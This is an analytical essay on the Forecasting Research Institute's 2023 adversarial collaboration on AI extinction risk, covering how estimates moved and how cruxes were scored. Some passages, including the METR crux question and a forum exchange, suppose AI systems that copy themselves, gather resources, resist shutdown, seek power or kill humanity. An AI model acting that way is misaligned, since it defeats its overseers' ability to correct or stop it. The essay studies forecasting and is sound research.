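If these critics were right, longer contact between better-chosen people should have narrowed the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its adversarial collaboration, which ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023, and published the results in March 2024.

### Participants and procedure

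The skeptics came from the tournament, where they had impressed the researchers or other participants with good explanations and a collaborative manner. All were superforecasters except two, who were domain experts. For the concerned group, the institute started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Several of these recruits had strong public records on short-range forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues give everyone an alias, starting with A to K for skeptics (Ash, Blake, Flint) and P to Z for concerned participants (Quentin, Teshi, Yael).

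The institute asked for three to ten hours a week and paid by the hour for up to ten. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the paid maximum over eight weeks. The median concerned participant worked 31, not far above the minimum of 24. Part of the difference came from extra work that the institute suggested only to the skeptics. It asked them to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on how advanced AI could make this century decisive. Most of them also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The skeptics also generally chose to spend longer on their forecasts and explanations. So the project was a more thorough test of whether superforecasters had failed to absorb the case for AI risk than of whether experts had failed to listen to skeptics.

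Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with one member of the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then tried to think of cruxes. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls, and a few pairs talked without a moderator. Most of the discussion took place on a forum set up for the project. Moderators started threads on the main areas of disagreement and stepped in a few times when the tone became combative.

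In one thread, Blake, a skeptic, asked why an effectively immortal AI system would hurry to kill everyone within a human lifespan when it could sterilise people slowly. The next morning, a moderator argued the other side, saying that because the universe is expanding, a system that wanted as many resources as possible would lose some every year it waited, and that humans who had built one such system might build a rival. Flint, another skeptic, replied that such a system should then ignore the Earth and leave quickly, since nearly all the resources are elsewhere. Blake thought a superintelligent system was unlikely to use its powers for something as narrow as collecting resources, but had already allowed for the possibility in the forecast, so the argument gave no reason to change it.

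Alongside these discussions, participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the staff turned about eleven of the most promising into forecasting questions, 33 in total, and collected "flash" forecasts that took about ten minutes each. The staff then wrote more rigorous versions of the best four, and participants spent about an hour on each. For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an AI-caused existential catastrophe would be if that event happened. The researchers used these answers to calculate how much learning the outcome of each question should change a person's estimate of the risk and how much it should narrow the gap between two people's estimates.

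Most of the questions concern events that could happen by 2030. They don't form a chain like Carlsmith's premises, so the participants never went through the argument for AI risk step by step.

### Whether each side could state the other's case

At the end of the project, the institute asked everyone for each side's three best arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues grouped the answers under short headings, which the table compares.

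| Argument | Its own side gave it | The other side gave it |
|---|---|---|
| **For lower risk (the skeptics' case)** | | |
| Many things would all have to go wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | Yes | Yes |
| The case for risk is mostly theoretical | Yes | Yes |
| People can probably control dangerous AI | Yes | Yes |
| Little evidence shows that AI will want to harm people | Yes | No |
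| 2100 is too soon | Yes | No |
| **For higher risk (the concerned group's case)** | | |
| Survival requires many things to go right | Yes | No |
| Base rates are a poor guide to something this new | Yes | Yes |
| Progress is fast | Yes | Yes |
| Instrumental convergence is likely | Yes | Yes, as a possibility |
| Alignment is a hard problem | Yes | Yes |
| Incentives make developers careless | Yes | Yes |
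| Powerful, poorly understood technology is risky in itself | No | Yes |

The lists match well, but some of the omissions are important. Blake wrote part of the concerned group's case in the voice of an exasperated opponent, complaining of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness". But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the skeptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that humanity survives only if many things go right. Nate Soares had made the same point against Carlsmith's chain. The skeptics may have left it out because few people raised it in the survey, where Rosenberg and colleagues quote only a three-word answer from Yael to support it. Wesley, a concerned participant, had put it to Blake in an earlier call, though.

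The concerned group's omissions may matter more. Its list lacks two skeptical arguments, one about how soon AI will far surpass people and one about how likely it is to develop goals that would lead it to kill them. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that these questions are two of the main sources of disagreement. Some individuals did mention the missing arguments; Quentin, for instance, thought the skeptics' most helpful point was how long it may take to integrate AI into the economy. As a group, however, the concerned participants recalled the arguments about the difficulty of extinction better than those about timing and goals.

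The skeptics also attributed to the concerned group the argument that people should be very cautious about extreme dangers, even unlikely ones. The group's own members used this argument much less. It makes sense as a reason for concern if you think the risk is 0.1%, but someone who puts it at 25% hardly needs it. The skeptics may have been describing what would worry them rather than what worried the other group.

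The survey was a fairly easy test of whether participants understood the other side's arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues did the comparison themselves, and they pooled each group's answers, so a match shows only that somebody in the group could state the argument, not that all eleven could. Participants also didn't have to say how much weight the other side gave each argument or how it would answer an objection. A harder test would ask people who hold a view to tell genuine statements of it from imitations written by opponents.

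The institute asked participants what they thought of the other group in general, but didn't ask directly whether they felt understood. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. In their comments, some people said the other group had misunderstood their arguments or got the facts wrong.

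Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against poor engagement and misunderstanding as explanations for the disagreement "moderate" in one part of the report and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, since they acknowledge that a deeper understanding may take longer to reach than the ability to summarise an argument. Lack of engagement also remains a possible explanation for the concerned group, who spent 31 hours on the project. It is less plausible for the skeptics, who spent 80 hours and heard the case from people chosen to make it well.

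### How the estimates moved

Participants estimated the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at the start of the project and again at the end.

| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001–3% |
| Skeptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4–65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

Among the skeptics, five people raised their estimates and four lowered them. A sixth estimate went up only because the original contained a typo. The group's median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% while its mean fell, so whether the skeptics moved toward the other side depends on which average you use. The median of eleven estimates is the sixth-highest, so we can learn very little from its rise about the other ten people. The skeptics' changes look much like what you would expect from people reconsidering a very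 uncertain number with no common reason to raise or lower it.

The concerned group's changes are less likely to be noise. Six people lowered their estimates, five kept theirs the same and nobody raised one. If each of the six had been equally likely to raise or lower their estimate, all six would have lowered it only one time in 64. Something probably pushed them in the same direction, but it may not have been the skeptics.

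Three of the six cited the policy response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators and the public were beginning to react. One person went from 60% to 30%, partly because public opinion had shifted enough to make a slowdown or international coordination more likely. Another, who went from 25% to 20%, said that important people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation and deciding that at least the European Union and the United States were somewhat likely to adopt rules that meaningfully reduced the risk.

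Of the remaining three, one had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans arose, possibly from the discussion. Another had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of it, and so may have been no less worried about AI than before. The third gave no explanation. So at most a few of the concerned participants lowered their estimates because of a skeptic's argument.

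The changes attributed to policy also cast some doubt on the search for cruxes. The concerned participants often didn't expect the answers to questions about particular policies to affect their estimates much, yet policy news led three of them to change their estimates within two months. Rosenberg and colleagues list this as a limitation, since their crux scores depend on how well people can predict changes in their own views.

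### Why the scale matters

The two medians were closer at the end than at the beginning, but how much closer depends on the scale.

| Gap between the medians | Start | End | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | 20% |
| Ratio | 250 | 167 | 33% |
| Log-odds | 5.81 | 5.34 | 8% |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

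log-odds(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Evidence multiplies the odds, so it adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. If two people see the same evidence and agree on its strength, their log-odds move by the same amount and the gap between their log-odds stays the same.

The gap in percentage points can shrink a lot in the same situation. Suppose good news about regulation halves everyone's odds of catastrophe. Someone at 25% falls to about 14%, and someone at 0.1% falls to 0.05%. The gap shrinks by 43%, although both people have learned the same thing about governments and neither has moved toward the other's view of AI. Since half of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited policy, much of the 20% reduction could have happened this way.

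Each group's share of the convergence also depends on the scale. In percentage points, the concerned group accounts for nearly all of it, 5 points out of 5.02, because the skeptics started at 0.1% and would have had to multiply their estimate many times over for the change to be visible. In log-odds, the concerned group accounts for 61% and the skeptics for 39%. The skeptics, who had put in more than twice as many hours, moved less on both scales.

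If you use the means, the gap between the two groups shrank by 16% when measured in percentage points but by only 2% in log-odds. Log-odds are the better measure of whether the groups came to judge the evidence more alike, and on that scale they converged little or not at all.

Rosenberg and some of the same colleagues published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Its abstract, reproduced on Tetlock's Wharton School faculty page, *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock*, differs from the 2024 report. In the report, the researchers described "mild convergence" and said that neither group had substantially updated toward the other. In the abstract, they write that neither group changed its long-term estimates at all. That is a fair summary of the skeptics but a rather blunt one of the concerned group, whose median fell by a fifth. The abstract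 also covers two studies, while the 2024 report covers a single project with 22 people. It contrasts AI experts with expert forecasters, which makes the disagreement sound more like one between professions than it was in 2023, when two of the eleven skeptics were domain experts.

### What the before-and-after comparison can't separate

The study had no control group of similar people who made the same two forecasts in April and May without taking part, so we don't know how far the concerned group would have moved just from reading the news. A handful of the tournament's forecasters mostly left their estimates unchanged that May, but that is too few people for a control. The study also had no group that talked without looking for cruxes and no group that answered the crux questions alone, so we can't tell whether splitting the question did anything that conversation by itself would not have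 done.

The institute also deliberately recruited people with extreme views. Someone who gives an extreme answer to an uncertain question tends to give a milder one the next time, with or without a discussion. This regression to the mean could make two groups chosen for their distance from each other seem to converge. The institute reduced the problem by taking new forecasts at the start of the project, when some of the regression should already have happened. One skeptic started at 3%, although all the skeptics had given extinction less than 1% in the tournament. One concerned participant started at 4%, although the institute had expected everyone in that group to be above 10%. Some regression could still have occurred between the first forecast and the last.

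Choosing extremes also left out people in between, such as the tournament's AI experts, who were much less worried than the concerned group. A superforecaster might have persuaded a typical AI expert more easily, or been more easily persuaded by one, but we can't tell from this study. On the other hand, the institute had looked for collaborative people in both groups, which should have made convergence more likely than among people with the same views who dislike talking to opponents.

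In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute asks whether a more intensive version would do better, perhaps with fewer people who work well together, support from research teams, more time, and meetings in person. That would be a stronger test of the complaint about engagement. It would also need a control group even more, because participants would have more news to react to over a longer project.

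### How other adversarial collaborations turned out

People who take part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't often change sides either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, most of them in psychology and economics. Ten (about 34%) reported that beliefs had shifted, seven (24%) reported no shift, and twelve (41%) gave answers the researchers classed as "complicated".

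A third of the scholars said yes when asked whether "either of you" had shifted, but a yes could refer to the other side, so it doesn't show that they changed their own minds. Scholars who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that their adversary had moved toward them. Five complained that their adversary hadn't moved enough. None said that the results had favoured their adversary's view over their own.

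The sample probably makes these projects look better than they are, because all the scholars came from projects that had produced a publication or were close to it, and nobody who had abandoned one replied. Isch and colleagues also relied on what people remembered, whereas the AI project recorded estimates before and after. By a simple count, the AI project did rather well. Leaving out the typo, 15 of its 22 participants changed their estimates, 11 of them toward the other group. But the two sets of figures aren't really comparable, because most people asked whether they had changed their minds wouldn't mention going from 21% to 18%.

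A bigger difference is that the other scholars had new data. They designed studies together, ran them and then had to interpret the results, but some said the findings were inconclusive and gave them no reason to change their views. One arbiter who had overseen several projects had never seen anybody entirely change their mind, but thought the results so far hadn't warranted it. The participants in the AI project agreed on questions whose answers might change their minds, but made their final forecasts in May 2023, and most of the answers were not due until 2030.

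## How a crux is found and scored

Rosenberg and colleagues gave each question two scores to tell in advance which ones mattered. Value of information (VOI) is how much a person should expect the answer to change their estimate, and value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer should narrow the disagreement between two people.

### The four probabilities

Call the final outcome *U*, here an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the candidate crux *C*. For each question, participants gave P(*U*), P(*C*) and P(*U* given *C*), their estimate of the catastrophe if the crux event happens. The researchers then calculated the estimate if it doesn't happen:

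P(*U* given not *C*) = (P(*U*) − P(*C*) × P(*U* given *C*)) / (1 − P(*C*))

The formula works because today's estimate must equal the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. If a forecaster puts the catastrophe at 20%, the crux at 35%, and the catastrophe given the crux at 28%, then the probability of the catastrophe without the crux is (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or about 15.7%.

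Some sets of answers are impossible. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% might give a crux a 5% chance and say the risk would then be 3%. But 5% of 3% is 0.15%, which is more than the total, so the risk if the crux doesn't happen would have to be negative. The researchers asked people to revise such answers and dropped the six sets (out of 647) that stayed impossible. They also dropped seven sets that implied a risk of exactly 0% or 100%, which they took to be mistakes. Four of the 13 dropped sets came from one question, whether the median superforecaster in 2030 would put extinction from AI at 5% or more.

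Calculating the fourth number saves participants time, but rounding can distort the result when the crux is very likely. Suppose someone whose forecast is 20% gives a crux a 95% chance and would raise their forecast to 20.5% if it happened. Their forecast would have to fall to 10.5% if it didn't happen, which is a large change. If they round 20.5% to 20%, the calculated figure also becomes 20%, and an important question appears uninformative.

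### Value of information

The VOI formula is based on the log score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, so a perfect score is zero and worse forecasts have more negative scores. If you move from an estimate *p* to a better one *r*, and *r* is right, your expected improvement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

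KL(*r* ‖ *p*) = *r* log(*r*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) log((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*))

VOI is the average of this improvement over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(*C*) × KL(P(*U* given *C*) ‖ P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × KL(P(*U* given not *C*) ‖ P(*U*))

With base-10 logarithms, the forecaster at 20% gains 0.0080 if the crux happens and 0.0027 if it doesn't. The VOI is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045.

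That number means little until you compare it with the most informative question possible, which is whether the catastrophe itself will happen. The VOI of that question is

−P(*U*) log P(*U*) − (1 − P(*U*)) log(1 − P(*U*))

and for someone at 20% it is 0.217. The crux therefore scores 2.1% of maximum (POM). The maximum is 0.24 for someone at 25% but only 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%, who is already nearly sure of the answer. The median concerned participant could therefore learn about 70 times as much, on this measure, as the median skeptic.

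Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But the raw KL divergence is nearly nine times larger for the second move. As a share of each person's maximum, the first move scores 4.9% and the second 0.8%, so percent of maximum is the better figure for comparing skeptics with concerned participants.

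For at least half of the concerned group, the person's most informative question scored 5.3% of the maximum or more. For at least half of the skeptics, it scored 9.5% or more. A question scoring about 5.3% would have a 20% chance of lowering a concerned participant's forecast of the risk from 25% to about 6%, and would otherwise raise it to about 30%. A question scoring about 9.5% would have a 20% chance of raising a skeptic's forecast from 1% to 3.4%, and would otherwise lower it to 0.4%. These scores are probably a little too high, because picking each person's best result from more than thirty quick forecasts also picks out some of their errors.

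### Value of discrimination

To measure how much two people disagree, the researchers add the KL divergences in both directions. If one person is at *p* and the other at *q*, the disagreement is

*D*(*p*, *q*) = KL(*p* ‖ *q*) + KL(*q* ‖ *p*)

For a yes-or-no outcome, this simplifies to

*D*(*p*, *q*) = (*p* − *q*) × (log-odds(*p*) − log-odds(*q*))

In other words, it is the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log-odds. VOD is the disagreement now minus the disagreement expected after the answer arrives:

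VOD = *D* now − [P(*C*) × *D* if *C* + P(not *C*) × *D* if not *C*]

The two people usually also disagree about P(*C*), so the researchers pool their forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux, and one with a negative VOD is a divergent crux. The best possible question would leave the pair in complete agreement, so percent of maximum is VOD divided by the current value of *D*.

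### Alice and Bob

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a nearly perfect crux with two imaginary people, Alice and Bob, who disagree about whether AI will cause "transformative" economic growth by 2030.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| P(*U*) | 1% | 40% |
| P(*C*) | 1% | 44% |
| P(*U* given *C*) | 90% | 90% |
| P(*U* given not *C*) | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Alice and Bob will find out in 2030 whether the growth happens. If it does, both will put the risk at 90%, and if it doesn't, their estimates will be 0.6 percentage points apart. The pooled probability of growth is about 8%, and learning the answer is expected to remove 99.3% of their disagreement. This is because they agree about what growth would mean for AI risk, and their disagreement is almost entirely about how likely growth is.

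### Blake and Yael

Real pairs are much less tidy. Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant, are the median pair (by percent of maximum VOD) on the strongest convergent crux the project found. That crux was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

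| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| P(*U*) | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| P(*C*) | 15% | 31.5% |
| P(*U* given *C*) | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| P(*U* given not *C*) | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Blake's odds on the crux are 0.15/0.85 ≈ 0.176 and Yael's are 0.315/0.685 ≈ 0.460. The geometric mean of these odds is √(0.176 × 0.460) ≈ 0.285, which converts to a probability of 0.285/1.285 ≈ 22.17%.

The next table uses this probability to work out how far apart the two would be, on three scales. (The log-odds are natural logarithms. The choice of base doesn't affect the percentages.)

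| Disagreement | Now | If yes | If no | Expected | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D* | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.401 | 0.466 | 5.35% |
| Percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 | 21.7 | 4.6% |
| Log-odds | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.81 | 4.91 | 1.7% |

The first row reproduces the 5.35% that Rosenberg and colleagues report. They also describe it as a fall from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, which doesn't follow. They seem to have applied a percentage calculated for *D* to the gap in points. Weighting the gaps in points directly gives 21.66, a fall of about 1.04 points instead of 1.22.

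The slip is small, and "about 5%" is still a fair description in percentage points. The log-odds row is more discouraging, because the best convergent crux is expected to remove less than 2% of the disagreement on that scale. Log-odds are the better measure of whether two people have come to judge the evidence alike.

Blake's view would barely change whatever METR finds. Yael would become more worried if METR finds the dangerous abilities, which would widen the gap, and less worried if it doesn't, which would narrow it. The expected convergence comes entirely from the second case, which both consider more likely.

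### Whose forecast of the crux

The 5.35% fall in expected disagreement comes from pooling two forecasts that give different results. With Yael's forecast of 31.5%, expected disagreement rises by 0.2%, while with Blake's 15%, it falls by 9.6%. Yael can't expect her own estimate of the risk to go down on average, because if she did, she should lower it today. Blake can expect it to go down because he thinks she overestimates the chance that METR will find anything.

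More generally, if two people give a crux the same probability, its VOD can't be positive. Neither expects either person's estimate to move on average, so the expected gap in percentage points stays the same as long as the same person remains higher. *D* is a convex function of the two estimates, so spreading them out around the same averages can only raise the expected disagreement or leave it unchanged. For example, Blake and another concerned participant, Zoe, both gave a 10% chance to a question about power-seeking AI, and that question's VOD for the pair is −0.08% of maximum.

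By contrast, Flint (a skeptic) gave METR's finding a 1% chance and Riley (concerned) gave it 55%. The question is expected to remove 23% of their disagreement. So a convergent crux needs two people who disagree about the near future. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts mostly agreed about the near future, so a near-term question could do little to bring their views closer.

The steps of a premise chain can be scored in the same way. For example, the crux could be whether the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's first four premises occurs, which has a probability of 14% on his figures and 10% on the superforecasters' final medians. If the damage occurred, the risk of catastrophe would be 38% on his figures for the remaining premises and 2% on theirs. If it didn't, both would be zero. The expected fall in *D* is about 9%, but if the damage did occur, both estimates of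 the risk would rise and the gap between them would grow from 5 percentage points to 36.

VOI also depends on P(*C*), because a person who thinks an event is very unlikely expects to learn little from asking about it. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore calculated how much each group expected the other to learn, by combining one group's probability for the crux with how much the other group would change its mind. For the METR question, the skeptics' median VOI is about 120 times higher when the concerned group's probabilities replace their own. If the concerned group is right about how likely such a finding is, the skeptics will learn far more from this question than they expect.

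### The limit on expected updating

The averaging rule also limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. Suppose your estimate is *p* and you give a chance *x* to later holding an estimate of *t* or more. Even if your estimate fell to zero in every other case, the average would be at least *x* × *t*. That average has to equal *p*, so

*x* ≤ *p*/*t*

A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore can't coherently give more than a 10% chance (0.1/1) to later putting it at 1% or more. Even 10% is possible only if the estimate would fall to exactly zero in every other case.

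The limit is much looser for the concerned group. Someone at 25% could coherently see up to a 77% chance of falling to 2.5% or lower, as long as the remaining 23% of outcomes would make them certain of catastrophe. Both changes are tenfold, but only the concerned participant can coherently think theirs is likely. This is one reason the skeptics expected so little from any question. It doesn't limit how far events will actually move them. A skeptic at 0.1% could be at 50% in 2030, but only after events they had thought very unlikely.

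One skeptic, who had started with a forecast of 0.000001%, noticed the rule during the project. On a call, the skeptic guessed that there was about a 50% chance of changing that forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. That guess was coherent only if the rise would at most double the forecast. The skeptic concluded that the forecast was probably too low and raised it tenfold, then tenfold again, admitting there was little logic behind the second change.

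Two other skeptics changed their estimates to fit their own calculations. One went from 1.5% to 1% to match their arithmetic on another question. The other's answers to Carlsmith's series of questions produced an estimate about a hundredth of the 0.2% they had given in the 2023 project. This skeptic explained that the 0.2% had included some hedging, and cut it to 0.1%.

Working through the parts of a forecast changed these three people's overall estimates, moving one towards the concerned group and two away from it. The last case also fits Soares's suspicion that chains of premises produce low numbers. The same person gave a far lower answer with the chain than without it, though the two outcomes were defined slightly differently.

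### Whether people far apart can share a strong crux

One question could in principle resolve most of a large disagreement, but Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that there is probably no such question when people disagree a lot, because if there were, they would already disagree less. In the paper's own example of one, Alice and Bob have coherent forecasts that are 39 percentage points apart, and a single question is expected to settle nearly all of their disagreement. They haven't already converged because they disagree just as stubbornly about economic growth.

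What coherence does require is a large disagreement about the crux. Suppose two people agree completely on what each answer would mean, so that both would go to *r*₁ if the crux happened and *r*₀ if it didn't. If they give the crux probabilities *a* and *b*, then

*p* − *q* = (*a* − *b*) × (*r*₁ − *r*₀)

Since *r*₁ − *r*₀ can't be more than 1, a crux can remove all the disagreement between two people only if their forecasts on it are at least as far apart as their forecasts of the catastrophe. For a concerned participant at 25% and a skeptic at 0.1%, that is at least 24.9 percentage points.

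The groups disagreed widely about some near-term events. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before release by 2030, and the median skeptic gave 10%. But learning the answer would not have changed the median participant's risk estimate in either group. A strong crux requires participants to disagree widely about whether an event will happen and agree about what it would mean for the risk, and the project found no question that had both for most pairs.

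A better version of the argument is that if Alice and Bob knew growth was their crux, they could study it and might converge before 2030. That would make strong cruxes rare among people who have already argued for months, at least when they can investigate the crux now. Studying the crux wouldn't help much with events that depend on discoveries nobody has made yet.

### Conditional trees

The institute also tried to find informative questions without bringing two opposed groups together. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked experts to build simplified Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The project ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and involved 21 AI experts and a group of highly skilled generalist forecasters, according to *Conditional Trees* (2024), a page on the forecasting website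 Metaculus where the public can answer some of the resulting questions. The final event in the networks was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. This matches the tournament's definition of extinction and is narrower than existential catastrophe, the outcome used in the 2023 collaboration.

The public series includes the four nearer-term questions that the study found most informative. One is whether revenue from deep learning will double every two years until 2030. Another is whether anyone will shut down an AI system before 2050 because it has sought power.

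A complete tree gets large quickly. Four yes-or-no questions produce 16 paths, so a forecaster would have to give 15 probabilities at the forks and 16 estimates of the final outcome. Metaculus instead asks for four conditional pairs, each linking the final outcome to one indicator, which takes only eight conditional estimates. Forecasters also directly estimate the outcome if the indicator resolves "no", which the 2023 collaboration had to calculate, so they can check whether the two estimates average out to their overall one. But separate pairs don't capture how the indicators work in combination, as a full tree would.

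The two projects overlapped, and the 2023 staff considered cruxes that the experts had proposed for their trees. But a question can be very informative to every forecaster without narrowing their disagreement. If they all give it the same probability, it can't be a convergent crux.

### What the scores leave out

The 2023 participants never forecast the risk on the assumption that several cruxes had gone a particular way, and adding up the scores of single questions can't replace such a forecast. The METR question appeared twice, once as a ten-minute forecast and once as an hour-long one, and the two versions scored 5.69% and 5.35% of maximum VOD for their median pairs. Their combined score would not be 11%, because the second answer would add nothing to the first.

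Several questions together can also have a higher VOI than the sum of their individual VOIs. Suppose a war will break out if exactly one of two rival countries acquires a new weapon, and each has an independent 50% chance of getting it. Learning whether one country gets the weapon leaves the chance of war at 50%, so each question has a VOI of zero, but learning both answers reveals whether war will break out. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the near-term indicators they examined don't explain most of the disagreement. Their scores support this for each indicator individually, but several modest cruxes might together explain much more.

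A conditional estimate can also be read in two ways. If the US government regulates AI by 2030, the regulation itself may reduce the risk, but its passage may also be a sign that something frightening has happened. A participant who would be more worried after the law passed doesn't necessarily think the law is harmful. Most participants seem to have answered evidentially, treating the event as news about the world, so the scores can't show which policies would make people safer. If one member of a pair reads the question causally and the other evidentially, they will appear to disagree about AI only because they answered different questions.

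Skeptical and concerned forecasters may also imagine different events when they answer the same question. When asked about an AI system that resists shutdown, a concerned forecaster may picture it holding off a powerful government, while a skeptic may picture a laboratory demonstration that only technically qualifies. Their conditional forecasts would then differ even if they would react to each event in the same way.

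Forecasts could change a great deal with more thought. One question concerned two AI disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group's median risk of existential catastrophe given those disasters was 37%. When participants spent about an hour on the question, it was 17%, so the disasters went from sharply raising the group's estimate of the risk to slightly lowering it. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Nobody can fully check such forecasts afterwards, because each crux will turn out only one way.

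Eleven people per group is a small sample. The 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant are not independent, because each person appears in 11 of them. To see how much of the VOI ranking was due to chance, Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new groups of 11 from the original participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. A few of the concerned group's top questions kept their places in nearly every draw. The skeptics' top question ranked above each of the others in about 75% of draws, but the order of their lower-ranked questions was mostly noise.

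## Whether forecasts that came due moved either side

Most of the 2023 crux questions aren't due until 2030, but some short-run questions from the 2022 tournament already have answers, which show how well each group judged the near future. To find out whether those answers changed anyone's estimate of extinction risk, someone would have to ask the same people again.

### Accuracy in the 2022 tournament

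By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They concerned bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the scores could show a large difference in skill.

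Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians didn't beat trend extrapolation. People who expect continuity do well on questions like these, which are a poor test of who would recognise a sharp break with the past.

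On AI, the experts did better. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve. (MATH is a test of competition mathematics, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.)

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
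| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. On average they had given these four outcomes 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

The experts made larger errors than the superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts therefore expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI. Their better record on AI may partly reflect a general tendency to expect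 fast technological progress, although the climate experts and the AI experts were presumably different people.

The institute also checked whether forecasters' short-run accuracy was related to their estimates of long-run risk. Every correlation was close to zero and none was statistically significant, so neither side can claim that the people with the best records share its view. A modest correlation could still exist. Only 38 questions had resolved, most of them not about AI, so each person's measured accuracy contains a lot of luck, which could easily hide such a correlation.

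More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he has, an onlooker should multiply by nine the odds that the experts understand AI better, and if he hasn't, divide them by only about 1.09 (0.99/0.91).

### What an olympiad medal is worth

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters' median forecast had been 2035 and the experts' 2030, so the forecasts were ten and five years too late.

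Morris's rule for weighing such results gives 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. Someone previously undecided between the two groups should now put the odds at 3.7 to 1, or 79%, that the experts understand AI better. If this person averages the groups' extinction forecasts of 3% and 0.38%, weighting each by the chance that it is the better guide, the average rises from 1.7% before the medal to 2.4% after it.

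Using the medal this way is generous, because it assumes that forecasters who were closer about a mathematics competition will also be closer about extinction. Multiplying all four ratios in the table, which gives odds of 65 to 1, is even more generous because the four results aren't independent. The same burst of progress contributed to all of them, so a forecaster who underestimated it on one question was likely to underestimate it on all four.

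Breaking Carlsmith's argument into premises makes it clearer that the medal is mainly evidence for one of them, the timelines premise that advanced planning systems will be possible and affordable by 2070. The superforecasters' final median for that premise was already 80%. If the medal made them certain of it and changed none of their other estimates, the product of their medians would rise by a quarter, from 0.21% to 0.26%. Carlsmith had given the premise 65%, so the same certainty would raise his estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%. Both estimates would rise, but the gap between them would widen from a factor of about 25 to about 30.

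Even if the superforecasters were badly wrong about how fast AI would advance, by their own estimates they would have little reason to worry much more about extinction, because most of their doubt was about what happens after misaligned systems start doing damage.

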